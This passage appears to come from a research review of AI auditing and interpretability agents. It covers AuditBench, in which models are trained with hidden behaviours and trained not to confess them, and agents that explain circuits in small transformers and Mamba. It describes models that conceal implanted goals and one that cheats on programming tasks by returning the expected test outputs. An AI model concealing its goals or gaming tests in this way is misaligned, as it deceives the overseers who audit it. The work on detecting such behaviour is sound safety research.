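Generating a hypothesis is harder when nobody has described the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

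With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the target model's responses, without using its internals. The most successful of these had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the prompts for this method itself, it did no better than with conversation. In two thirds of those runs it never used the method.

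Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest targets. For models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Results for individual behaviours could differ a lot from these averages. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles.

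Activation tools do better on some implanted behaviours than on natural ones, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training can leave a concept active even when nothing in the prompt mentions it. If a model has a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its activations during an unrelated conversation, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the `randomNum` example, the cause was in the prompt, so a description that mentioned max and min would not have stood out.

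Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy and finding the right one among many is hard, which is almost the opposite of what Karvonen and colleagues conclude. One of their models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents responded by asking general coding questions and missed the cheating.

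The two conclusions are compatible because the agents had different starting points. Karvonen and colleagues gave their models a precise description of an anomaly, which rules out most possible causes. The agents in *AuditBench* had to notice the anomaly first. Activation tools may therefore be more useful for finding an anomaly than for explaining one that someone has already described.

### Agents that explain circuits

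Editing prompts can show what causes a behaviour, but not how the network produces it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can explain the parts of a circuit once someone has located them. They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, so the roles of the 163 components tested were already known. For each component, the agent observes its activity, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by ablating the component or replacing its activations. If the test fails, the agent can try again, with up to three attempts in total.

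The table gives scores from 0 to 1, except for the test plans, which people rated from 0 to 2 on a smaller sample.

| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of description | Correct overall task | Quality of test plan (0–2) | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
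| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would score 0.44, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agent's descriptions were, on average, only a little better than partly correct.

Khan and colleagues conclude that validation fails more often than hypothesis generation. The three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that followed from their observations, but their tests often covered only part of the claim or failed because of programming errors. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. A hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong, so these results don't show that the agents' first ideas were good.

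An agent can also give a plausible answer without testing it. Claude Code, a general programming agent, identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did on 31 of the circuits. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them, and in four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network.

Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini described the ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the ordinary way. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct, while GPT-5.4 got six right and Gemini only one. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activity was related to the answer. Ablating the component could have shown that this assumption was false.

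### Recurrent and state-space models

No published work appears to test natural-language autoencoders, activation oracles or circuit-explaining agents on recurrent or state-space models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that researchers have mostly applied tools of this kind to transformers. Khan and colleagues study only transformer circuits, and Karvonen and colleagues do not compare architectures. An agent could build on earlier studies, cited by Mohan and colleagues, of a language circuit in Mamba and of what Mamba's memory retains.

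Editing prompts should work on these models without changes to the method, because it needs only the model's answers. A natural-language autoencoder could read the activations between Mamba's blocks, as other tools already do. But those activations may omit information that the hidden state carries forward and the model uses only later. A description might show that the model represented a name when it appeared in the text, without showing whether the name was still in the state 500 tokens later. Finding that out would require training a verbaliser on the state itself or ablating the state partway through the text.

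Agents that explain circuits would also need different tools for Mamba. Khan and colleagues gave theirs ready-made functions for inspecting attention patterns, which a pure Mamba model doesn't have. An agent studying Mamba would need to read step sizes and hold them constant, reset the state, and silence individual channels. The heads that Jiang and Zhang studied would make a good first test, because an agent that looked at their step sizes without intervening would probably misjudge what the heads do.
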